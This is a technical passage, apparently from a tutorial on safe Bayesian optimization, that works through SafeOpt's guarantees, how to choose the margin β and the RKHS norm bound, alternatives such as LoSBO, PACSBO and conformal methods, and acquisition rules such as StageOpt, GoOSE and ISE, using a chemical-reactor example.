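The schedule for β ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value at every setting in every round. The rest of the proof assumes that this holds and uses no further probability.

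If x′ is in the safe set, then some setting x has l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The true value f(x) is at least l(x), and f cannot fall by more than L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) ≥ h and x′ is safe.

The accuracy proof divides the search into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage the intervals only narrow, so the sets of maximizers and expanders can lose points but not gain them. The algorithm always tests the point in these sets with the widest interval. Testing a point with a wide interval yields a lot of information, and the total information from t readings cannot exceed γₜ, so the intervals cannot stay wide. After n tests in one stage, the widest interval is no wider than the square root of C₁β²γₜ/n, which falls below ε with enough tests.

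At that point, either the safe set grows or it already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). Suppose some setting x in the reachable set is still outside the safe set, one step from a safe setting z, so that f(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ h. Since u(z) is at least f(z), z is an expander, so its interval is narrower than ε. The lower end of that interval is then at least f(z) − ε, which is enough to add x to the safe set.

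The safe set can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times, because each stage adds at least one setting and, if the confidence intervals are correct, never adds one outside R̄₀(S₀). This is why |R̄₀(S₀)| appears in the formula for t*.

Once expansion is over, the best safe setting is always a maximizer, because the upper end of its interval is at least its true value, and no other safe setting's lower end can exceed that value. Its interval is narrower than ε, so its lower end is within ε of its true value. The algorithm returns a setting whose lower end is at least as high, so that setting's true value is also within ε of the best.

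### Several limits and changing conditions

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the proof to their separate safety constraints. A different neighbor may certify a setting as safe on each constraint. For example, 80 °C might certify 85 °C on pressure while 90 °C certifies it on vibration. The performance intervals determine the maximizers, and the constraint intervals determine the expanders. Of these settings, the algorithm tests the one with the widest interval for any of the functions.

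That last rule compares quantities in different units. A pressure interval 0.5 bar wide can't be meaningfully compared with a yield interval 3 percentage points wide, and converting the pressure to kilopascals would multiply its width by 100 and change which experiment comes next. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function, or rescaling the data.

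Their guarantee has the same two parts, but γ now covers q + 1 readings per trial for q constraints, which raises the number of trials in the bound. A further theorem covers contexts such as the cooling-water temperature. Safety holds across all contexts jointly if each has a known safe setting. The accuracy guarantee applies only to contexts that have come up often enough, and the number of trials depends on the order in which contexts arrive, which the operators do not choose.

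### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

Most users do not run the 2015 algorithm as written. A Lipschitz constant is hard to specify, and the kernel already contains an assumption about how fast the function changes. In the quadrotor work, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore judged the safety of each setting by the lower edge of its own confidence band, as in the reactor example at the start. They also stopped intersecting each band with those from earlier rounds, so the safe set can shrink after a lower-than-expected reading.

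The expanders also need a new definition. For each safe setting, the software adds an imaginary, noiseless reading equal to the upper edge of the band there, recomputes the model, and counts how many new settings would then pass the safety test. Refitting the GP for every candidate is slow, but the algorithm needs only the most uncertain expander, not the full list, so it can skip some of the refits. The SafeOpt Python package contains both this version and the 2015 original.

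On the eleven settings, the variant is more cautious than the original at first. After the reading of 2.7 at the seed, it certifies only 1, 2 and 3, because the lower edge at 0 and 4 is −1.5. A second test, at 3, gives a reading of 2.3, which raises the lower edge at 4 to 0.3, so the variant certifies 4 too. With a longer length scale, the variant would have expanded faster than the original, and nothing in the algorithm would have made it allow for a drop of 1 per step.

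Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the variant is still safe if β follows the schedule in the theorem, but they could not prove that it explores everything it should. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) solves part of this problem by redefining the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant, as the settings a cautious search could reach for every well-behaved function under the GP. Tokmak and colleagues keep the structure of the original and replace the term L·d(x, x′) with the function's RKHS norm times a distance computed from the kernel. Their method no longer needs L, but it depends more on the RKHS norm, which is also unknown.

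Sui and colleagues had already suggested a compromise that admits a setting if it passes either test. Their accuracy guarantee still holds, but with a slightly worse count. In the example, the term |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, which is 7, becomes the total number of settings, 11. They say the compromise makes the algorithm less sensitive to the choice of L, which is true only when L is too large, because the model's band can then admit settings that the Lipschitz test rejects. When L is too small, the Lipschitz test admits unsafe settings, and the second test can't exclude them because passing either test is enough.

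### When the assumptions are wrong

If any of the assumptions is false, the theorem guarantees nothing. A wrong Lipschitz constant can lead to an unsafe test almost immediately. Suppose the operators in the example had set L to 0.5. The first test would then have certified every setting up to 6 as safe, since 2.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. Setting 6, the only unsafe one, would also have been a possible maximizer with the widest interval, so the search would have tested it second.

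A less visible error is to choose the right kernel family but the wrong length scale. The true function may then fall outside the class of functions that the proof covers, as Fiedler and colleagues point out. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the length scale before the first run and advise against re-estimating it from incoming data, which is routine in ordinary Bayesian optimization. The algorithm chooses where its own data come from, and a length scale fitted to such data can produce a band that no longer contains the true function.

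The bound B on the RKHS norm enters β directly, so underestimating it makes every interval too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function whose norm was 10, with an accepted risk of 1 percent. With the correct norm in the formula, no run violated the threshold. With a value of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, more than thirteen times the accepted rate. The rest of the set-up was ideal, including the kernel and a slightly generous Lipschitz constant. But a very large B can make the intervals so wide that no setting beyond the seeds ever passes.

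The theorem also assumes that f stays the same throughout the trials. Taking the overlap of old and new intervals is harmless when f is fixed, but it becomes a hazard if f changes. A lower end of 1.3 at setting 4 would stay in force even after the catalyst had aged and the true value had dropped to 0.8. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adds time as an input to the kernel and requires a known limit on how much f can change between trials. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, widens each old interval by that amount before taking the overlap, and subtracts the amount once more in the safe-set test.

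Suppose f can fall by up to 0.2 between trials. Right after the test at 4, setting 5 still passes, because 1.3 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.1. One round later, if no new reading has tightened the interval, the lower end at 4 is 1.1, the result is −0.1, and setting 5 leaves the safe set. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues prove safety for limits that keep moving, but their proof that the search finds a near-optimal setting covers only periods when the function doesn't change. In their tests on synthetic functions, TVSafeOpt did better than SafeOpt on both safety and performance, and it stayed within its limits in a case study of gas compressors. Both results depend on the assumed rate of change, which replaces the assumption of no change and is no easier to check during the search.

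## Setting the safety margin

SafeOpt's proof of safety depends on the margin factor β, but hardly anyone computes it. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fixed β at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none before their own that used a value for which the proof holds. A β of 2 gives roughly a 95 percent interval for only one setting at one moment.

### Why the band must hold everywhere at once

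If the model is right, the true headroom at any one setting has a 2.3 percent chance of lying below the lower edge of a two-standard-deviation band. SafeOpt uses the lower edge at every setting in every round, so there are many chances for an error. Across 20 settings with independent errors, the chance that at least one lower edge is too high is 37 percent. Neighboring settings share much of their error, which reduces this figure, but each new reading moves the whole band and can introduce new errors.

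The search also tends to admit settings whose safety the model overestimates rather than underestimates, because a setting enters the safe set when its lower confidence bound rises above the threshold. These overestimates can lead to unsafe experiments.

Even the 2.3 percent is an average over many functions drawn at random from the GP. The operators have one reactor with one fixed headroom curve, and if that curve is more irregular than a typical draw, the band can fail in almost every campaign. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10, drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set. On average, the band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function.

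The readings came from only a quarter of the range over which the band was checked. Far from any reading, the band is the prior, zero plus or minus 2, so a function that exceeds 2 there falls outside the band however good the data are. Such a failure can do harm only if the band's lower edge is above the function's true value at a setting the search later tests.

### A margin that software can compute

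The formula that most proofs used until recently, published by Chowdhury and Gopalan in 2017, contains the most information that any t readings could provide about the function. That quantity is hard to calculate and makes the band wide. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity that depends only on the runs actually made:

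β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is the user's upper bound on the RKHS norm of the function. R limits the size of the noise, and for normal noise it is the standard deviation. As before, λ is the noise variance in the model, K is the matrix of kernel values between past settings, and δ is the accepted risk for the whole search. The determinant grows with every run that adds information. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues built a computable β into SafeOpt and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt.

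In this example, the norm bound is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 (so λ = 0.01), and the accepted risk is 1 percent. The three runs are so far apart that their kernel values are practically zero. K is then the identity matrix, and the determinant is 101³, whose logarithm is 13.85. The risk term is 2 ln(100) = 9.21. The square root of the sum of these two terms is 4.8, and since R/√λ = 1, β is 6.8, more than twice the customary 2 or 3. A second formula in the 2024 paper lacks a square root over the determinant and would give 8.1, which is wider than necessary but still safe.

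| Change to the example | β |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| All three runs at the same setting | 5.9 |
| Ten well-separated runs | 9.4 |
| Accepted risk of 0.1 percent | 7.3 |
| Norm bound of 4 | 8.8 |

Cutting the risk tenfold adds about half a standard deviation to the safety margin, while doubling the norm bound adds two. A constant β also leaves out the increase that comes with more runs.

In the reactor example, with runs at 80 and 90 °C, the same norm bound and risk give β = 6.2. The hottest permitted setting is then just above 91 °C, compared with about 94 °C for β = 2.

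### How often a narrow band leads to harm

Fiedler and colleagues compared several margins on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs for each function. The 1,338 unsafe runs that resulted from an understated norm were on the worst of these functions. With β fixed at 2, 2,862 of the runs on that function tested an unsafe setting. The table also gives the averages, and its norm-bound rows use an accepted risk of 1 percent. The last row is for LoSBO, which does not use β for safety.

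| Margin | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Norm bound 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

With the norm bound at 2.5, the failure rate averaged over the test functions is 0.86 percent, below the accepted 1 percent. A developer who looked only at this average would have approved the bound, despite the failures on the worst function. The guarantee has to hold for each function, because the user is optimizing only one.

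The correct bound produced no violations in a million runs, although the accepted risk allowed for 10,000. It was therefore wider than these functions needed, and almost a third of the runs never left their seed. Final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum covered after 20 trials. Each seed lay in the same safe interval as the maximum, so a run that never left its seed could still score well. A wide bound would reduce performance more if the seed were poor.

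### A norm that nobody can look up

The difficulty in using the formula is choosing B, the bound on the function's RKHS norm. A function in the RKHS is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and its squared norm is the double sum of αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). With the reactor's kernel, a single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. Abrupt changes need large weights of opposite sign, which raise the norm quickly. If the headroom falls from +1 to −1 bar over 5 °C, half a length scale, its norm is at least 4.1, and if it falls that far within 1 °C, the norm is at least 20. This kernel is so smooth that a curve with a kink has no finite norm.

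An engineer may know roughly how fast headroom falls with temperature, but that slope does not determine the norm, which also depends on how the slope changes and on the kernel. The norm also covers the whole search range, so a cliff at 110 °C counts in full even if the search never goes beyond 95 °C, and cliffs are most likely in the unsafe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a cliff, using a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a factor *a* at every step. At *a* = 0.9999 the distance slowly shrinks, and at *a* = 1.0001 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in *a* produces an enormous change in the result.

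Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Some describe the norm as an energy that penalizes rapid variation, which helps intuition but gives no number. Others compute it from function values, but they need exact values, and finitely many values give only a lower bound. For example, any curve that passes exactly through the reactor's two readings, 1.5 bar at 80 °C and 1.0 bar at 90 °C, has a norm of at least 1.5, but no finite set of readings can rule out a sharp change between or beyond them. Engineers can't find B by trial and error either, because the safety requirement applies from the first run.

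The reactor also shows how setting B too high can stall the search. Suppose the operators know that the headroom at 90 °C is exactly 1.0 bar and have no other data. With B = 2, they can certify settings up to 4.7 °C away. With B = 6, they can certify settings only up to 1.7 °C away, so a search that moves in steps of 2 °C could never leave its seed, however often it repeated the run there.

### Refitting the length scale during the search

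Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against refitting the length scale during a safe search, and the reactor example shows why. Refitting usually means choosing the length scale that makes the readings most probable. With the reactor's two runs, and the prior variance and noise held fixed, this would raise the length scale from the assumed 10 °C to about 21 °C. Without any new run, the safe set would gain the same four degrees as when the length scale was doubled by assumption. A safe search takes its readings where the curve is gentle, so the fitted length scale stays long until a run reaches the place where the curve steepens.

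Refitting the kernel also invalidates B, because B bounds a norm that depends on the kernel. A function that falls from +1 to −1 bar over 5 °C has a norm of at least 4.1 with a length scale of 10 °C and at least 8.1 with 20 °C. Extending the 2021 formula to fitted length scales was left as an open question in the paper that introduced it.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong length scale by giving the model one four times too long, with the computed β. About one run in ten had a violation. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function. Wrong length scales also led to a violation in a racing-car experiment, described in the section on robots and process plants. A length scale five times too short degraded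 the search more than one that was too long. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made almost no difference.

When separate models describe performance and safety, the software can refit the performance model freely, because only the safety models determine what the search may try. A shorter length scale in the safety models is usually more cautious, but it can also raise the norm, so B may have to rise too. Tokmak and colleagues describe an earlier method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause that keeps shortening the length scale and raising the norm bound so that the model's class of functions eventually includes the true one. That method has no safety guarantee and no way to detect when the class is large enough.

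### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues responded by removing the GP from the safety test. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, it adds to the safe set every x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′, so f(x′) ≥ h. If both limits are right and the seeds are safe, it is certain that no run violates the threshold, without the small risk δ. The GP still chooses which safe setting to test, so refitting β and the length scale can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

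Suppose the reactor's gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar and the headroom never changes by more than 0.2 bar per degree. Subtracting the gauge error from the reading of 1.0 bar at 90 °C leaves 0.8 bar, enough for 4 °C, so settings up to 94 °C pass. Setting E to twice the gauge error lowers the highest passing setting to 93 °C, but every setting that passes then has a true headroom of at least 0.2 bar, so no reading there can fall below zero and trigger a needless emergency stop. If the scatter is real variation in pressure between runs, the doubled E also makes each run safe, not only the average.

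In the tests above, LoSBO covered more of the distance to the maximum than SafeOpt with the correct norm. But the comparison favors LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues computed its Lipschitz constant from the true function, added 10 percent, and used bounded noise whose limit they knew. Normal noise has no limit, so with real instruments, choosing E means judging how rare a larger error would be. LoSBO uses each reading separately, so ten readings at 90 °C certify no more than the highest one alone, whereas a GP averages them. The proof that SafeOpt finds the best reachable setting does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some cases, though they found none. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB applies the same rule to searches over more variables.

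Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Estimating it from trials would be circular, since the trials must already be safe. Unlike a norm, though, a slope can come from knowledge outside the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* names physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources. An engineer can also check a claim such as "0.2 bar per degree" against records, but not one such as "norm at most 2".

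### Estimating the norm from the readings

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's band and estimates B during the search. The norm of the model's prediction approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly would be too optimistic. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) corrects it in two steps. First, a small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from the norm of the prediction and from how densely the readings cover the range. Second, the algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the readings to within the noise, and calculates their norms. If the network's estimate is below the average of these norms plus a statistical margin, the algorithm generates more functions and, if the estimate still falls short, multiplies it by a safety factor.

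The estimate is cautious when data are scarce. For a function with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The guarantee holds only if the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true function's. The user influences this by choosing how large the functions' random weights may be, and if that limit is too small, the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and the paper leaves a proof that the search is safe for future work. On a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances upright on a rotating arm, PACSBO tuned two controller gains in 15 samples without a failure.

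The 2025 successor supplies the missing proof. Its method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, ranks them by norm, may discard roughly the top 8 percent, and uses the highest remaining norm as B. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around past settings, so a steep change far away no longer widens the confidence band near the seed.

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a real system is a single fixed function and that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief. With the values they used, the guaranteed probability of a search without violations is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. This guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence, because the sample of random functions might be unrepresentative.

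In 200 trials on functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, when about 20 underestimates were allowed. These functions came from a generator much like the one the method uses, so the trials are weak evidence about plants that look different. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the threshold when its bound was 1 and missed the optimum when its bound was 25. The new method found the optimum without violating the threshold. In six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander with added wind, SafeOpt often violated the limits with a small bound and mostly stalled with a large one. A run of 30 trials on the pendulum had no violations.

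### Bounds from simulated scenarios

The same group's later methods generate random samples, called scenarios, and take their extremes as limits. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 work on noise models applies this to the measurement noise. The user supplies a noise model that a computer can sample, and the noise may have heavy tails or depend on the setting. For each run, the algorithm uses the largest sampled error as the noise limit, and it calculates β from these limits. In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the standard margin led to violations and the scenario margin did not, but the standard margin assumed a very small noise level.

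Their settings let each run's noise exceed its limit with a probability of up to 10 percent, so over a long search the noise will probably exceed the limit in some runs. Lowering this probability is practical when sampling is easy. For a single measured quantity, about 70 samples are enough for the first run at 10 percent, and about 7,400 at 0.1 percent. Whatever the probability, the user must still know the norm.

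*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies scenarios to the whole function and needs no norm. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a distribution for their random weights. The algorithm draws random combinations of the shapes and adjusts each one to fit the readings. The lowest and highest values at each setting form the edges of the band. The shapes may contain jumps, so the band can describe a plant that switches abruptly, which ordinary kernels handle badly.

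This approach assumes that the plant is another draw from the user's model, and the researchers have not yet studied what happens when that model is wrong. Their basic theorem required 21,338 random functions for one band over 1,000 settings. A second method, which checks afterwards how many of the functions touch the band's edges, needed a final sample of 674 and drew 1,877 in all. On the pendulum, 20 trials caused no violation, although the guarantee allows each trial a 10 percent risk. If every trial carried that full risk independently, 20 trials without a violation would happen only about one time in eight. The band was therefore probably more cautious than the guarantee requires, at least on this machine.

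### Allowing a fixed share of violations

Conformal prediction corrects a model's stated uncertainty by using its record of past errors, and so needs no assumption about the function. Its online form adjusts the correction after every trial. In a simple version, the algorithm changes β after each run by

β ← β + η(v − α)

where v is 1 if the run violated the limit and 0 otherwise, α is the share of violations the user accepts, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, a violation raises β by 0.9 and a clean run lowers it by 0.1. Adding up the changes over T runs shows that the share of violations equals α plus (final β − initial β)/(ηT). β can't rise indefinitely, because once it is so large that only the seeds pass, violations stop. The last term therefore shrinks as the search goes on, and aiming slightly below α makes up for it.

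SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, is based on this kind of feedback, so its cap on violations holds for any constraint function. When readings are noisy, the algorithm adds caution and requires only a known limit on how often the noise makes an unsafe setting look safe.

Under the simple rule, β keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, so the search tends to use up its allowance of violations. With a cap of 10 percent, 50 trials may include five violations, and the rule counts a slight excess the same as a ruptured vessel. The researchers' example is drug discovery, where a company wants to limit how many candidate molecules turn out to have side effects.

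### Choosing an assumption to defend

| Method | What the user must vouch for | What then holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the computed β | Kernel, length scale, norm bound, noise limit | No violation in the whole search, with probability 1 − δ | Stalls if the norm bound is generous |
| LoSBO | Steepest slope, largest noise | No violation | No proof that it finds the best reachable setting |
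| PACSBO | Kernel, and random functions at least as irregular on average as the true one | The norm estimate is high enough, with a chosen probability | Many random functions per round |
| PACSBO's 2025 successor | Kernel, and a true norm that is a typical draw | No violation, with a probability of 89 percent in its tests | 1,000 random functions per region and round |
| Noise scenarios | Kernel, norm, a noise model to sample from | As for SafeOpt, also with heavy-tailed noise | Long searches need a strict noise limit |
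| Function scenarios | A model that could have produced the plant | Each trial is safe with a chosen probability | Hundreds to thousands of random functions per round |
| SAFE-BOCP | Seeds, and a noise limit if readings are noisy | Violations stay below a chosen share | Violations are likely |

The best choice is the method whose entry in the second column the user could justify to a safety reviewer who knows the equipment. LoSBO is the best choice when even one violation is unacceptable and an engineer can derive a maximum slope from physics, with the noise limit taken from calibration records. The maximum slope must hold everywhere the next step could land, including the steep region just past the safety limit.

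Methods that treat the plant as a random draw are easier to defend when the plant belongs to a population of similar plants. A manufacturer that has tuned 50 similar machines can check whether the random functions resemble the curves it measured, and whether the bands would have contained those curves. For a one-off plant, only the designer's opinion supports the assumption. Conformal methods suit searches in which each failure ruins only a batch or a sample.

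Users who can't defend any row may still run SafeOpt as a cautious search, relying on the equipment's own shutdown system for protection. They should compute β for several norm bounds and record which one they used. They can also watch the norm of the model's prediction, which normally stays below the true norm. If it rises above B, B is probably too low and the search should stop. In the reactor it is already about 1.5 after two runs, close to a bound of 2. Near a runaway reaction, the headroom may steepen faster than anyone can bound, so the operators may do better to end the search range at the highest temperature where the heat balance still gives a slope.

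## Choosing the next experiment when the most informative are the least certain

The margin factor determines which settings the search may try, but not which one to try next. That choice is hard because the most informative settings tend to barely pass the safety test or fail it.

Information theory puts numbers on this conflict. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a run has probability p of causing harm, finding out whether it does yields on average

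H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Finding out whether a run causes harm yields 1 bit of information when the chance of harm is 50 percent, but only about 0.08 bits on average when the chance is 1 percent. It would take at least twelve of the safer runs to learn as much as one of the riskier runs. A safe search would hardly progress if each run revealed only whether its own setting was harmful.

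### Learning about a setting without running it

Safe methods make progress because each run gives a numerical measurement, not just a safe-or-unsafe result, and the kernel uses that measurement to predict nearby settings. In the reactor example, the operators have run the plant at 80 and 90 °C and want to know whether 100 °C is safe. The model predicts a headroom of 0.28 bar there, with a standard deviation of 0.74 bar, so the chance of harm is about 35 percent. The table shows how much information one more run would provide, on average, about whether 100 °C is safe.

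| Next run at | Chance of harm in that run | Information about 100 °C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | practically zero | 0.003 |
| 92 °C | 2 in a million | 0.22 |
| 94 °C | 2% | 0.44 |
| 97 °C | 21% | 0.66 |
| 100 °C | 35% | 0.81 |

With β = 2, the safe set ends at about 94 °C. A run there would provide more than half as much information as a run at 100 °C and would cut the standard deviation at 100 °C from 0.74 to 0.39 bar. It would provide about three times as much information about 100 °C as about its own safety, which is already nearly certain.

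A run at 92 °C would provide half as much information as one at 94 °C, at a tiny fraction of the risk. Operators who can run a few more trials could therefore stay slightly inside the edge of the safe range. But the figures depend on the kernel, and a probability as small as 2 in a million is only as reliable as the model's assumption about the shape of the curve.

### Why a search finds its model's mistakes

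Expanding the safe set means testing near its edge, where an over-optimistic model is most dangerous. A setting that only just passes with β = 2 has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If the search tests 50 such settings and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or about 69 percent.

This calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If they are, 2.3 percent is correct for each borderline setting no matter how the algorithm chose it, and the only problem is that small risks add up.

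Errors in the model's estimates can make every setting that passes a safety test unsafe, even when the test rarely misjudges a setting. Suppose that 1,000 settings all lie just below the safety threshold, so all are unsafe, and that the model's estimate of each has an independent normal error. If the test admits settings whose estimates are at least two standard deviations above the threshold, it will wrongly admit about 23 of them, or 2.3 percent.

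The experiments in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022), which all used β = 2, fit this pattern. On random functions drawn from the GP that the algorithms used as their model, 0.01 to 0.05 percent of trials were unsafe. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, whose behavior was not drawn from a GP, the rate was about 5 percent for both selection rules tested. A correct model should have kept the rate well below 2.3 percent, because most trials in a search are not borderline.

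The uniform confidence band from the previous section prevents both problems with probability 1 − δ, because it covers whichever settings the algorithm picks. This guarantee holds only if the kernel, norm bound, noise limit and seeds are right.

A simpler remedy is to divide the accepted risk among the trials. For a total risk of 5 percent over 50 trials, each trial may carry 0.1 percent, which corresponds to β ≈ 3.1. In the reactor, that lowers the edge of the safe set from 94 °C to just under 93 °C. The total risk then stays within 5 percent, provided the model is correct.

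Avery and colleagues adjust the margin after each run, using the same kind of violation feedback that SAFE-BOCP uses. This feedback comes from the settings the algorithm selected, so it includes the effect of selection.

### Expanding everywhere, first, or on demand

SafeOpt tests whichever maximizer or expander has the widest confidence interval. Tokmak and colleagues still used this rule after replacing the confidence bounds. Its main weakness is that it enlarges the safe set in every direction, even those that can't contain the best setting. If the reactor's yield peaks at 85 °C and clearly falls after that, SafeOpt will still run trials near 94 °C to find out whether 96 °C is safe.

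StageOpt, the algorithm of Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separates the two jobs:

1. Compute the safe set and the expanders as SafeOpt does.
2. Test the expander with the widest interval for a safety quantity, ignoring performance.
3. Stop expanding when all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy, or when the trials set aside for expansion run out.
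4. Spend the remaining trials on an ordinary acquisition function, such as the upper confidence bound, restricted to the safe set.

Each stage uses only one kind of quantity, so StageOpt never compares a pressure interval with a yield interval. The first stage doesn't need performance readings, which helps when measuring yield takes a laboratory analysis and measuring pressure takes only a gauge. The safety guarantee is the same as SafeOpt's. On the eleven settings worked through earlier, StageOpt would test 2, 4 and 5 and finish expanding after three trials, while SafeOpt needed four. But in the reactor whose yield peaks at 85 °C, StageOpt would waste as many trials above 94 °C as SafeOpt, and it would run them before looking for the peak.

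Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, present GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on to any ordinary optimizer that expands the safe set only when the search for the optimum requires it. GoOSE keeps the usual safe set and a larger "optimistic" set of settings that could be reachable if the uncertain values are as favorable as the band allows. The optimizer picks a setting from the optimistic set. If that setting is already in the safe set, GoOSE runs it. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertain settings outside the safe set, for example by distance from the optimizer's pick. It finds the highest-ranked one that a run inside the safe set could certify, and makes the most uncertain run that could certify it. This continues until the pick enters the safe set or drops out of the optimistic set, and then the optimizer picks again.

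In the reactor, an optimizer that has located the peak at 85 °C would keep picking settings near it, so GoOSE would not need to approach 94 °C. In the worst case, GoOSE needs about as many safety measurements as the upper bound in SafeOpt's theorem, but it makes them only if the optimizer's picks require them.

The saving depends on how good those picks are. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that an optimizer with little data may pick a distant, poor setting, and GoOSE may then use many trials trying to reach it. The example with eleven settings has a milder form of this problem. With no data near setting 10, the upper end of its interval stays at about 4, higher than at any tested setting, so the optimizer will pick it. GoOSE then has to test setting 5 to learn that it can't get past setting 6, just as SafeOpt did.

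### Measuring the information directly

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all use the width of an interval to approximate how much a run would reveal. Information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), from Bottero and colleagues, calculates the information directly, as in the reactor table. For each safe setting x and any other setting z, it computes how much a reading at x would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then runs the x from the pair with the largest average reduction.

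The exact average has no closed formula, so the method approximates the uncertainty about z, in bits, by

H ≈ exp(−0.46 (μ(z)/σ(z))²)

where μ and σ are the predicted headroom and its standard deviation. With this approximation the average becomes a short calculation. The rule needs no expanders, Lipschitz constant or grid of settings. It also allows for noise that differs between settings, because a noisy reading reveals less. SafeOpt's interval widths don't take that difference into account when the algorithm picks a run.

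ISE only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds a second score, the information a run would give about the highest achievable performance, and picks the setting where the larger of the two scores is highest. The researchers also tested a search that used only the second score inside the safe set. It did well when one function served as both objective and safety constraint, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place for the optimum. It did very poorly when the objective and constraint were independent functions, because it then had no reason to test the edge.

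This combined rule, ISE-BO, can still enlarge the safe set in useless directions, because its safety score ignores performance. *Transductive Active Learning* proposes a rule called ITL with a single target group, which contains every setting that might be both safe and the best, including those not yet in the safe set. ITL runs the safe setting that gives the most information about the whole group. In the reactor with a peak at 85 °C, 96 °C would leave the group once its yield was clearly too low to be the best, and ITL would then stop trying to learn whether it was safe.

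### What the comparisons found

| Rules compared | Test problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StageOpt, SafeOpt | 30 random sets of functions per scenario, 10 seeds each, 100 trials | StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast and found good settings sooner |
| GoOSE, StageOpt, SafeOpt | 40 random functions of one variable, 10 of two | GoOSE's trials came closest to the optimum on average, with a clearer lead in two variables |
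| ISE, StageOpt | 100 random functions of two variables, 100 trials | ISE certified at least as much of the range as StageOpt with any Lipschitz constant tried |
| ISE-BO, SafeOpt | 50 random draws in two variables, 100 trials | About equal |
| ITL, SafeOpt, ISE | Two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter | ITL equal or better on all three |

Every row comes from a test in which the inventors of a new rule compared it with older ones. The functions in the first four rows were random draws from a GP, which suits methods that assume a GP. The StageOpt test may also have put SafeOpt at a disadvantage, because the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the objective. Comparing raw interval widths would then favor runs that reveal performance over runs that enlarge the safe set. The GoOSE test used one function as both objective and constraint.

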